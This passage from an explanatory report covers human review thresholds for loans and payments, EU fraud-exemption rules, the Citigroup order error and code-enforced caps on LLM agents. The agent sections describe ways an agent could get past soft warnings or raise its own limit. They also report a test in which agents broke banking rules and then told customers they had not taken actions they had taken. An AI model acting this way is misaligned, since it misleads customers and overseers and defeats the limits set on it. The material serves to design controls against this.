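Singh and colleagues also derive a break-even figure, but for the cost of a review rather than the amount. It is the reduction in error costs per case divided by the share of cases referred. When they raised the cost of a missed bad case from 5 to 50, the break-even review cost rose from 0.82 to 4.35. Review is worthwhile for larger loans for the same reason. However, each test assigns the same cost to every missed case, so a default on €500 counts as much as one on €25,000.

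A different approach, learning to defer, trains the model and the referral rule together on records of human experts' decisions, and aims to send each case to whoever is more likely to get it right. This corrects a weakness of referral by uncertainty, because a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the analyst, and then review doesn't help. But learning when analysts are right requires cases with both an analyst's decision and a known outcome. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it lacks the cases that would show how often analysts refuse good loans.

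The number of referrals also depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patients' medical records and looked for the cheapest review policy that met a reliability target. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Meeting a target of 76% required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A lender choosing between two credit models of similar accuracy could see a similar difference in review costs. Chatrath and colleagues also chose each policy on one set of cases and tested it, unchanged, on another. A lender should set its thresholds the same way, since a threshold tuned to last year's loans will look better on those loans than on new ones.

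The break-even formula uses both the amount and the score, so it avoids the worst mistakes of using either alone. But like every method that starts from the model's estimate, it can fail when that estimate is wrong. If the model estimates a 0.5% risk for an applicant whose true risk is 40%, the table rules out review at any amount, so nothing limits the loss. The simple amount threshold was meant to limit such losses by sending every application above a set amount to a person.

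A lender can allow for the possibility that the model is badly wrong. Suppose that among applicants with a score of 0.5%, the score is right for 97%, while the other 3% have a true risk of 40%, perhaps because their documents are false. The average risk in the group is then

0.97 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 40% ≈ 1.7%

and the formula gives a threshold of about €13,000 instead of none. The 3% is a guess, and a lender may have little evidence for it. Still, almost any honest guess produces some amount above which even the safest-looking loan deserves a review. It makes sense to let the threshold vary with the score below that amount and to refer everything above it.

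### When reviewers run out of time

So far, we have assumed that an analyst is free to review each case. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and refers 8% of them. At 30 minutes each, the 80 referrals take 40 hours to review. If the analysts have 35 hours a day between them, they finish 70 cases, and the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 20 working days, 200 applicants are waiting, and a new referral has almost three days of work ahead of it.

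Referring 7% would balance the two on paper, but queues would still form, because analysts can't use the spare hours of a quiet Tuesday on a busy Thursday. In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average number of cases waiting or under review is

ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. The result is 4 cases at 80% and 19 at 95%, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 100%. A lender that wants prompt decisions has to pay for some idle time.

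The lender with 80 referrals could hire someone for another five hours a day, which would only just stop the backlog growing. It could also ask the analysts to finish each case in 26 minutes, but they may then catch fewer bad loans. If the shorter review costs €35 and catches 40% of bad loans instead of 50%, the threshold for a loan with a 2% risk rises from €9,900 to about €12,300, so the lender should send fewer loans to review.

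The remaining option is to refer fewer cases, dropping first those where review is worth least. The lender can do this by adding a surcharge to *c* and raising it until the referrals fit the hours available. A surcharge of €10 moves the same threshold to about €12,400. The surcharge represents what the analyst's time would be worth on the next case in line, so it should be zero when analysts are idle.

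Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how large this surcharge should be. They study a language model that answers questions and gives a confidence level for each answer. The system either accepts the answer or puts the question in a queue for human experts. Each accepted wrong answer, each review, and each period a question spends in the queue has a cost. They show that the lowest-cost policy refers a question when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the future cost of making the queue longer. The threshold therefore depends on the length of the queue. With fifty questions waiting, the system may accept an answer that it would send to an expert if the queue were empty.

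Suppose each day a case waits costs the lender €5 in lost applicants. With 200 cases in the queue, a new referral waits about 2.9 days, which adds €14 to the €40 cost of review and raises the threshold for a 2% risk from €9,900 to about €13,400. The correct threshold is higher still, because the new case also delays the ones that arrive after it.

Saketos and colleagues also consider a system that starts without knowing how reliable each confidence level is. It gets the correct answer only for questions it refers, and only after the expert has finished. If the first few answers at some level happen to be right, a naive system starts accepting every answer at that level, so it gets no more reviews that could correct its estimate. Their algorithm assumes a deliberately low accuracy until enough reviews have come back, so it refers more answers at the start. In a test with 50,000 medical exam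 questions and a small Qwen model, taking the review queue into account made no difference when the experts kept pace, but it was essential for keeping costs down when they didn't.

The moving threshold would carry over to lending fairly easily, but the learning method would not, because it assumes that experts are always right. A loan analyst can be wrong, and a default that reveals the mistake may come a year later. The method also relies on feedback from the cases experts review, whereas a lender eventually learns whether the loans it approved automatically are repaid but never learns whether those its analysts refused would have been.

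Other methods divide cases among reviewers. Saketos and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Alves and colleagues that assigns cases to individual experts, using estimates of each expert's error rate and a limit on their workload. This could suit a lender whose analysts specialise, for example in self-employed applicants.

A threshold that rises and falls with the backlog has two drawbacks that these models leave out. Identical applicants can get different treatment on different days, which is awkward to explain to them. And anyone who learns that large loans are more likely to skip review on busy days can apply then. The upper amount, which guards against a badly wrong model, should therefore stay fixed, and cases above it should wait for review however long the queue is.

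### Amounts fixed by law in EU payments

Payment fraud is so rare that firms need some sign of risk besides the amount before they send a payment to an employee for review. According to the European Central Bank, fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024 came to 0.033% of the value of card payments and 0.001% of the value of credit transfers. Suppose a review costs €5, catches half of all fraud and never stops a good payment, and the whole amount is lost if the fraud succeeds. Using those rates as *p*, the break-even amount is about €30,000 for a card payment and €1 million for a transfer.

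EU law applies its amount thresholds to a much cheaper check called strong customer authentication. The payer must provide at least two of these three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The check costs the provider little, but it annoys customers, and some abandon the purchase. The break-even reasoning still applies, but *c* now stands mainly for lost sales.

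The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which is in force, allows a provider to skip authentication for contactless payments of up to €50 and for online and other remote payments of up to €30. Before authenticating again, the customer is also limited to either a total amount (€150 for contactless payments, €100 for remote payments) or five payments in a row. These amounts are the same for every provider.

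For larger remote payments, a provider may skip authentication up to each amount below if its own fraud rate is no higher than the figure shown for that amount.

| Largest payment without authentication | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments of that type divided by the value of all remote payments of that type, both over the past 90 days. It includes fraud even if the provider recovered the money, and covers authenticated payments as well as most exempt ones. The ECB's figures don't show which row a typical provider would reach, because they include payments in shops, where card fraud is rarer.

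A low fraud rate isn't enough by itself. The provider must also score each payment in real time, and it loses the exemption for that payment if it finds any of six warning signs:

- abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer
- unusual information about the payer's device or software
- malware during the authentication procedure
- a known pattern of fraud
- an abnormal location of the payer
- a high-risk location of the recipient

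The table roughly follows the break-even formula. If *L* is 100% and review never refuses a good payment, the formula keeps *p* times the threshold constant. Multiplying each card rate by its amount gives an expected fraud loss of 13, 15 and 5 cents on the largest exempt payment. For credit transfers, the results are 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 cents. The law thus allows larger amounts as the fraud rate falls and keeps the expected loss within a fairly narrow range, though it is clearly stricter at the €500 limit for card payments.

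For example, a card provider with a fraud rate of 0.05% may exempt payments of up to €250. If its rate rises to 0.08%, it must immediately report this to the authorities and explain what it plans to do. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop exempting payments between €100 and €250. It can still exempt payments below €100, because 0.08% is under the 0.13% limit for those payments. To get the higher limit back, it needs one quarter at or below 0.06% and must show the authorities the evidence. An auditor checks the method and the reported rates at least once a year.

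This design is cruder than a threshold based on each payment's risk, because a safe customer of a provider with a lot of fraud gets the lower limit too. But the limit depends on fraud that has actually happened, so a provider can't raise it by adopting an optimistic model. When fraud rises suddenly, though, the provider may keep using the higher limit for up to two quarters. A lender could use the same approach, raising its automatic limit only after defaults have stayed low for some time, but it would have to wait much longer for the evidence because borrowers take months to default.

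New legislation will replace the framework behind these rules, but had not done so by early December 2026. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October. The European Parliament still had to approve it. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December as the provisional date for the vote and late 2028 or 2029 as the expected start for most of the provisions.

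The regulation doesn't set new amounts for these exemptions, so the limits of €30, €50, €100, €250 and €500 still apply. The agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, one year from the regulation's entry into force to draft the exemptions. It must base each one on one or more of four criteria: the level of fraud risk, the amount or recurrence of the payment, the payment channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. A firm that builds the current limits into its software should therefore make them easy to change. The exemptions remain optional, so a provider can always ask for authentication when a payment looks risky.

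The regulation will also affect thresholds that firms set for themselves, because it changes who bears the loss. When a fraudster poses as the customer's own bank and persuades the customer to pay, the bank will have to refund the full amount if the customer tells the bank promptly and reports the fraud to the police. According to The Paypers, this right doesn't cover investment scams, romance scams or fake police officers. A bank that counts only its own losses, and now refunds a tenth of such payments, would set *L* at 10%. For a group of payments with a 0.1% risk of this fraud, a €5 review that catches half of it and stops no good payments would then save the bank more than it costs only for payments above €100,000. Once the bank has to refund all such payments in full, *L* rises to 100% and the threshold falls to €10,000.

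## Checking the decision before money moves

Even when a loan application passes every input check and falls below the amount threshold, the software can return a result that the lender shouldn't act on, such as an approval at the wrong interest rate or no decision at all. The gate therefore needs another set of checks between the decision and the payment. These checks only confirm that the decision is complete, consistent and permitted by the lender, without assessing the borrower again.

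### Five checks on a loan decision

Suppose the applicant with a 4% chance of default asks for €3,000 over 24 months. The break-even amount at that risk was €3,970, so the software may settle the case alone. It approves the loan at 9% a year, with a monthly payment of €137.05. The gate could then apply these checks:

| Check | A failure it would catch | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is exactly "approve", "refuse" or "refer" | "approve subject to documents" | Refer |
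| The amount, length and interest rate are within the approved schedule | A rate of 0.09% | Hard block |
| A separate calculation gives the same payments and total | A monthly payment of €13.71 | Hard block |
| The stated reasons match the decision | An approval with the reason "income too low" | Refer |
| The answer is complete and on time | No decision after ten seconds | Refer |

The list of permitted values protects the lender only if the payout program uses it correctly. A program that pays unless the decision is "refuse" will also pay if the decision is "refused", "error" or blank. The payout program should pay only if the decision is exactly "approve".

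The approved schedule sets the maximum amount and term and the range of rates for each product and risk level. A rate of 0.09% can arise when one program writes 9% as 0.09 and the next reads it as a percentage. The lender would then earn about €3 in interest over the two years instead of €289. But if the schedule allows any rate from 7% to 12%, checking against it won't catch an 8% that should have been 9%.

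The separate calculation uses the standard formula for equal monthly payments:

monthly payment = *A* × *i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)<sup>−*n*</sup>)

Here *A* is the amount, *i* the monthly rate (0.75%) and *n* the number of payments. The calculation should start from the application and the schedule, because if it starts from the figures in the decision, it will repeat any error in them and confirm a wrong result. For a batch of payments, the program should add up the individual amounts and compare the sum with the authorised total, which Bithumb's system did not do.

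A decision and its stated reason can be inconsistent when different parts of the software produce them. For example, a refusal for low income should fail the check if the applicant earns more than the lender's minimum. The check can't confirm that the stated reason is what lowered the score.

A missing or late answer should count as a referral. This is harder when several programs judge the same payment. Handschuh and colleagues describe a payment desk where fixed rules check limits and blocked accounts but can't interpret a payment description saying that the chief executive has approved it by phone and nobody should call back. A language model can interpret the description but sometimes overlooks a limit. Their "Fail-Safe Union" ranks the outcomes as release, hold and block, and applies the strictest verdict. A source that fails to answer, or returns a word outside the list, counts as "hold".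 Adding a check can then never loosen the result, and a server failure stops payments instead of releasing them. Handschuh and colleagues found two hackathon systems that did the opposite, one recording an unreachable model as "yes" and the other recording an unreadable reply as "clean".

Holding a payment when either the rules or the model flags it leads to more needless referrals. If the rules hold 3% of good payments and the model independently holds 4%, together they hold 6.9%. But they also miss fewer bad payments. If the rules miss 40% and the model misses 50%, together they miss only 20%, though the gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same payments. The method suits payments better than loans, because a held payment is usually delayed by a day, while a lender that refuses a borrower loses the business. A lender that combines verdicts this way should refer an application when they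 disagree, rather than refuse it.

### The Citigroup order of 2 May 2022

In the best-documented failure of such checks, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm typed a number into the wrong field. No AI was involved, but the case is still relevant because checks have to stop a bad order whether a person or a model produced it. The firm had the usual hard blocks, soft warnings and people watching the results. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated the failure and published their findings.

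According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader set out to offset part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building such a basket was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly, which accepts either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, and the system built a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

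One field on the screen should have exposed the mistake, because it multiplies the number of units by the previous day's closing price. But the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader checked only this one.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, but only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling through the list. The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second window then showed the total value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

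The orders went to a trading algorithm, which started selling the shares in small portions spread over the day. Further controls in the trading system stopped most of the orders.

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system removed them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
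| The trading system suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Meanwhile, the people monitoring the trades did not know why the market was falling. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about very large orders. The covering staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the selling had ended.

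The trader noticed something wrong on a risk screen at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, a broad index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

### Hard blocks on the total

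Citigroup's hard blocks in London applied to each order separately, with limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth $1.27 billion, so most of the orders passed. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. That block would have cancelled the whole basket, but Citigroup had never extended it to London.

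London also lacked a second hard block that, according to the FCA, would have cancelled every order in the basket. The order system blocked any order above 95% of a stock's normal daily trading volume if the order bypassed the trading algorithms, but gave only a soft warning if the order used them.

Within two weeks, Citigroup lowered the per-order limit from $2 billion to $250 million and added both missing blocks. The block on the total matters more than the lower per-order limit, because 349 orders just under $250 million would still come to $87 billion.

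Even so, $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A mistaken basket of $3 billion would pass this block, though it is larger than the $1.4 billion that Citigroup actually sold. A firm can't easily set the block much lower if it sometimes has good reason to trade such sums. For unusually large amounts below the block, it needs soft warnings that people read, or a referral to someone else.

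### Soft warnings that people read

The most useful of the 711 messages should have been the soft warning for baskets above $100 million. Because the price feed was down, it showed only a notice that the system could not find a total. According to the PRA, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read it. If a check can't run, the gate should stop the case, as it should for a missing score.

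Traders also had reason to expect false alarms. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader explained that the window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported three months earlier that managers in Europe were not monitoring which soft warnings traders overrode. A record of those overrides would have helped the firm find the false alarms and shorten the list.

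A better window would show the basket's total at the top, beside the size of the desk's usual orders, and list the 349 individual orders only on request. Displaying the right total isn't enough, because the second window showed $196 billion and the trader still clicked "OK". The window could also ask the trader to type the intended total instead of clicking a button, but people can copy a figure without thinking about it. Above some amount, a colleague should have to approve the order.

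### Who may change a limit

The PRA also reports that in another of Citigroup's systems, traders made about 985 changes to a limit on value between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm required. Only 31 of these were increases, and the traders didn't know that they needed approval. The system should have refused the changes, because a limit is not a hard block if the people it restricts can raise it.

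One of the controls that suspended orders on 2 May had also become too loose. It stopped the sale of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order began. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error. The control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion, and would have suspended more at 5%. Firms often need to loosen a limit in an emergency, but the change should have an expiry date, so that the old limit returns unless someone renews the exception.

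Removing a check that looks redundant can also go wrong. In January 2021 Citigroup's engineers switched off some checks in one system because another system already performed them. A software bug switched off others as well, including the check for duplicate orders. In May, one client's order generated more than a million orders, at about 600 a second, before staff cancelled it.

### Why an agent's cap belongs in code

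Some firms now let a language model propose payments, refunds or trades as part of an agent, a program in which the model chooses each action and other software carries it out. Soft warnings offer little protection against an agent's mistakes. If a payment tool returns a warning but accepts a second request marked "confirmed", the agent can add that word as easily as a trader can click a button.

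An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never refund more than €50", is also unreliable. The model processes it as text, along with everything the customer writes, and may not follow it. The customer may argue or paste in text that looks like a new instruction, or the model may add up the fees incorrectly. A cap in ordinary code avoids these problems because the code compares the refund with the limit after the model has produced its answer.

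Handschuh and colleagues call this arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model proposes an action, and a rule admits it or refuses it with a reason. Suppose a customer wants €180 in fees back and the bank allows €50 in refunds per conversation:

1. The model proposes a refund of €180. It has no means of making the payment itself.
2. The code looks up the limit, refuses the refund and returns the reason.
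3. The model proposes €45. The code admits this, makes the payment and records it.
4. The model proposes another €45. The total would be €90, so the code refuses.
5. The model proposes passing the case to a supervisor, and the code does so.

Without this cumulative limit, the model could have paid out the full €180 in four refunds of €45.

The arrangement works only if the payment system accepts instructions only from the gate. An agent that can edit the gate's settings or has the payment system's password can bypass the cap. The code must also independently look up any fact that determines the limit. If business customers may receive €200 and the code takes the customer's type from the model's proposal, the model can raise its own limit by writing "business".

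Handschuh and colleagues recommend giving the model a list of allowed actions in advance and still checking its output. They also limit the number of attempts, since a model may keep proposing actions that break the rules. They only ran a demonstration of this pattern and did not measure how much it helps. A cap on refunds also won't catch mistaken refunds below it.

### Two published systems

Ryt Bank, a licensed bank in Malaysia, lets customers make payments by typing a message such as "Transfer RM10 to Mike". *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A language model extracts five fields from the message: the recipient's name, the bank, the account or phone number, the amount and the purpose. A schema validator checks them, and the model asks the customer about anything missing. The bank's other software then checks the balance, applies the transaction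 limits and screens for money laundering. Finally, the customer sees a summary and must approve, decline or edit it.

Malaysian rules also require a second proof of identity for payments above 250 ringgit (roughly $60). For transfers between people, this also applies once the day's total exceeds 250 ringgit. For payments to merchants, only the size of each payment counts, so ten payments of 240 ringgit need only ordinary confirmations. Like any soft warning, the approval step works only if the customer reads the summary. But the customer is the person whose money is at stake, and knows whether "Mike" is the intended recipient.

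*An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes an investment program that has not yet handled real money. A trained model recommends trades, and the user has to confirm each one. Before the program creates an order, the code that connects to the broker applies a default cap of $5,000 per order. It also limits how much of the portfolio one stock may make up and how fast the program may invest idle cash, and it halts trading after a large daily loss. Every broker connection uses the same checks, so a developer who adds a broker doesn't have to remember to write them again.

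A language model also reviews each recommendation. It may look up news and prices, and it can cancel or flag a trade, but it can't propose one or relax a limit. The rules for cancelling are numerical. For example, the model must cancel a trade if the share's price has moved by 10% or more in ten days. The program then takes the price change directly from the data source, recalculates the result and overrides the model if its answer differs.

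Pishehvar calls the reviewer fail-safe because it can only restrict trades. But if the reviewer fails or someone disables it, every recommendation goes to the user as if the reviewer had approved it. Under the rule that silence counts as caution, the program would hold those trades. The order cap and the user's confirmation still limit the risk, but a trade that the reviewer would have cancelled can reach the user without a warning.

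### A test of agents against banking rules

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, measured how often agents break a bank's rules when the bank's software does not stop them. The simulated bank carried out every action an agent chose, including forbidden ones. Its manual contained rules on fee refunds, credit withdrawals, disputed payments and other matters, most of them adapted from EU law. Four language models each handled 156 cases in five set-ups, for a total of 3,120 conversations.

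The agents broke a rule in 287 conversations, or 9.2%. On fee refunds, where the rule was a simple cap of €50 per conversation, or €200 for a business, they were right in 87% to 96% of cases, depending on the set-up. Huyut chose cases close to the limits, such as two fees that are each small enough to refund but together exceed the cap, so the rate of broken rules would probably be lower with ordinary customers.

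The agents did much worse when a rule required counting days. Customers could withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days of signing it, and the agents handled these cases correctly only 67% to 71% of the time. The date in the simulation was 26 October 2026, so the earliest signing date that still qualified was 12 October. Ordinary code gets this right by subtracting the signing date from the current date.

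In one setup, a second copy of the same model reviewed each action before it took effect. This reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without increasing wrongful refusals, though the models processed about 1.8 times as much text. Accuracy on the withdrawal rule stayed at 66.7%, probably because the reviewer made the same mistakes with dates. Huyut therefore recommends enforcing date limits and cumulative limits in code.

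In 26% of the violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal and then wrote that it could not do so because the period had expired. The share was 41% when the model wrote its list of actions before its message. In several of those cases, it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal. A manager who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The check that reasons match the decision would catch many of these cases if the gate held the action until it had compared the action with the message.

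The 26% is approximate. Huyut's simulated customers always replied with the same prepared message, which sometimes assumed that the agent had refused, and this may have prompted the denials. Huyut also used moderate-sized models that a bank can run on its own computers, and switched off their step-by-step reasoning. The strongest current models would probably make fewer mistakes with dates, but a bank would gain nothing by having them do the date subtraction.

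### Spending limits in agent payment standards

When an agent shops for a customer, the merchant and the payment provider are separate firms, and they need to know what the customer has allowed. Published standards for agent payments therefore attach the customer's limits to the payment.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats an agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker and requires all validation to run in deterministic code. A customer who won't be present at the purchase first signs an "open mandate" listing constraints, on a screen that no language model may operate. The agent later prepares a "closed mandate" for a particular purchase. The firm that supplies the card details or other credentials checks the closed mandate against each constraint on the payment before releasing the credentials, and the merchant checks it against each constraint on the goods.

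AP2's *Payment Mandate* can limit the amount, the payees, the dates, and how often the agent may pay. In one example, the customer allows up to $200 for a single merchant within an hour, and the agent makes a $199 purchase. A mandate for repeated payments can also include a cumulative budget. The firm that checks the budget has to keep the running total itself, since it can't trust the agent to report it.

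The AP2 specification is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a payment as a whole number of cents, so $200 is written as 20000, but another example gives a maximum of 100.50. It states no unit for the budget and gives 1000.00 as an example. A firm that mistook cents for dollars would raise a customer's limit from $200 to $20,000. Firms that adopt AP2 should agree on the unit with their partners and reject decimals wherever the specification requires a whole number.

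The Agentic Commerce Protocol, another standard, leaves enforcement to the merchant's payment provider. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI sets a maximum charge and an expiry time based on what the customer has selected in ChatGPT. The provider receives these limits and returns a token that the merchant uses to collect the money. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the token works only once. The request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* also names the merchant and the checkout session, so an agent can't use the same permission for a different purchase.

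Changing a cumulative limit can accidentally reset the spending counted against it. At the payment company Dakota, customers who wanted to change an agent's limit used to have to cancel the mandate and create a new one, which gave the agent a full budget again. Dakota now carries the spending over. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly limit of 10,000 and the customer raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left.

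## What manual review adds

The break-even formula depends on the share *d* of bad loans that a lender's analysts catch and the share *f* of good loans that they wrongly refuse. The values used so far were guesses. Two large studies of real lending provide better ones, or at least a way to think about them, although their results seem at first to conflict. At a European bank, sending risky mortgages to a second person cut defaults by more than half. At an American car lender, removing people from the decision raised profits and reduced defaults.

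### A bank that moved its threshold

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied a major European bank that sorted mortgage applications with a "traffic light". The details below come from the working version, Berg (2014).

A branch loan officer entered the applicant's income, living costs and debts, the size of the loan and the value of the home. The bank's software used these to calculate a rating, from 1 (best) to 12, and a loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. The loan officer could approve a "green" application alone, but a "yellow" one also needed approval from a risk manager in a central office. The bank refused "red" applications, fewer than 1% of the total, without further review. Fixed rules determined which applications got a second review, but a loan officer still had to approve even the green ones.

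Berg's data cover 76,372 applications made between February 2008 and September 2011, of which 11% were yellow. Until April 2009, an application was yellow only if the loan exceeded the value of the home, which could happen because the bank also financed taxes and brokers' fees. In May 2009 the bank tightened the rule. Applicants with ratings of 6 to 8 now needed a risk manager's approval if they borrowed more than 90% of the home's value, and those with a rating of 8 needed it if they borrowed more than 72%.

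The table shows loans of 90% to 100% of the home's value. A loan counts as a default if, within two years, the borrower fell 90 days behind or became unlikely to pay.

| Rating | Default rate before May 2009 | Default rate from May 2009 | Risk manager's approval from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% | not needed |
| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% | needed |
| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% | needed |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% | needed |

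Defaults fell in every row, partly because the economy was recovering. Loans rated 5 show roughly how much defaults would have fallen without the new rule, since their default rate more than halved with no risk manager involved. If loans rated 6 had improved in the same proportion, 6.6% would have defaulted. In fact, 2.5% did, which is about 60% lower.

Berg made the same comparison across all the loans, allowing for differences between borrowers, and found that the odds of default fell by about 60%. A second method, comparing loans on either side of the new threshold, gave a fall of 66%. This result would be misleading if the bank had also changed its prices or bonuses at that rating, so Berg checked with the bank's staff, who used the threshold only to decide which cases went to a risk manager.

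### Why the riskier loans defaulted less

After May 2009, loans with a rating of 6 defaulted less often than loans with a rating of 5, although the bank's software rated them as riskier. Before then, they had defaulted more often. The later figure for rating 6 includes only loans that a risk manager had approved, so many of the worst applications were no longer among them. Loans with a rating of 5 still included their worst cases because only a loan officer, whom the bank paid by volume, had looked at them.

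Loan officers could also have produced this pattern by changing the figures in risky applications until they turned green. When Berg instead sorted the loans by the figures officers first entered, the estimated effect of review shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, though the estimate became less certain.

A lender can look for the same reversal in its own loans. If loans just below the review threshold default more often than loans just above it, manual review is probably useful, and lowering the threshold may be worthwhile.

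### How many bad loans the risk managers caught

Berg reports that the risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they reviewed. Near the threshold, their review lowered the loan default rate from about 5% to about 2.5%. These rounded figures are enough to estimate *d* and *f*.

Take 100 referred applications, of which 5 would default. The risk managers refuse 20 and approve 80, and 2.5% of those 80, or 2 loans, default. The 20 refusals must therefore have included 3 bad loans and 17 good ones. This gives

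*d* = 3 / 5 = 60%

*f* = 17 / 95 ≈ 18%

The first figure is close to the 50% assumed earlier, but the second is far above the assumed 5%.

Review may still have been worthwhile. The bank expected to recover 69% of the amount when a yellow loan defaulted, so *L* was about 31%, and each 100 referrals avoided losses equal to 3 × 31% = 93% of one loan. Berg puts the bank's margin at about 1% a year, so the 17 good loans would have earned 17 × 2% = 34% of one loan over the two years in which Berg counted defaults. With an average loan of €139,000, the difference is about €820 per referral, which pays for many hours of a risk manager's time. The benefit is smaller over the whole life of a loan. A ten-year mortgage repaid in instalments earns roughly 5% in total, so the lost profit nearly cancels the avoided losses unless review also prevents defaults after the second year.

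These estimates attribute the whole improvement to refusals, but some of it may have come from loan officers who expected questions and so did not submit hopeless cases. In slides on the study (May 2014), Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate, the official who argued against proposed saints in the Catholic Church. Few candidates failed, but the prospect of an opponent kept the quality of proposals up. If loan officers responded in the same way, *d* is lower than 60%, and the reviewer is still useful in a way that a count of refusals would not measure.

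### Car loans assigned at random

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, directly compared human underwriters with a model. A large US car lender introduced automated underwriting around the start of 2013 but kept its human underwriters, and randomly assigned each application to one or the other. According to Jansen and colleagues' slides (2021), the lender assigned about 2 million applications from more than 4,000 dealers this way, which led to about 140,000 loans.

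In relative terms, the model's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and defaulted 6.8% less often. The underwriters' loans returned a profit of 26.4% on the money invested, and the model's returned 2.7 percentage points more. The model's default rate was 1.6 points lower than the underwriters' rate of roughly 23%. These were risky loans, with an average interest rate of almost 19%. Part of the extra profit came from interest rates that were 0.44 points higher on the model's loans.

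People and the model did about equally well on safe, simple loans, but the model did better on riskier and more complex ones. Its advantage in profit was 4.1 points among borrowers in the lowest quarter of credit scores, compared with 1.9 in the highest quarter. Among borrowers with the heaviest debts relative to income, it was 3.6 points, compared with 1.3 among those with the lightest. The advantage also grew with a loan's complexity, measured by how far forecasts of default tend to miss for loans of that kind. This is a problem for the designer of a gate, because the cases referred to reviewers are the ones that look risky or hard to predict, where people did worse than the model.

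One explanation in the slides is that people struggle to weigh many numbers at once. According to the published appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the model put the borrower's figures into an equation, while the lender's underwriters used printed guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers, each with its own interest rate. A borrower who only just qualified for a tier got the same rate as the safest borrower in it.

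The other explanation is how the underwriters were paid. An early draft of the study, *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), mentions that they earned a monthly commission. The lender was also bidding against several others for each loan, so underwriters had a reason to offer attractive terms to borrowers who might not repay. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and the underwriters' loans clustered just below that limit. Among loans in that range, the model's had a default rate 8 points lower than the underwriters' after three years, and the model's advantage in profit rose to 7.5 points.

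Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, also distinguishes better incentives from better processing of information. The experiment can't fully separate their effects, because the lender replaced the commission and the printed guidelines at the same time.

### How far the two studies conflict

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies changed different things.

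| | Berg | Jansen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the lender changed | A second person had to approve | A model replaced the person |
| Who decided before | A loan officer paid by volume | An underwriter on commission |
| Who decided afterwards | The loan officer and a salaried risk manager | The model |
| What they decided | Whether to lend | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Loans | European mortgages | US car loans to risky borrowers |
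| Change in defaults | More than 50% lower | 6.8% lower |

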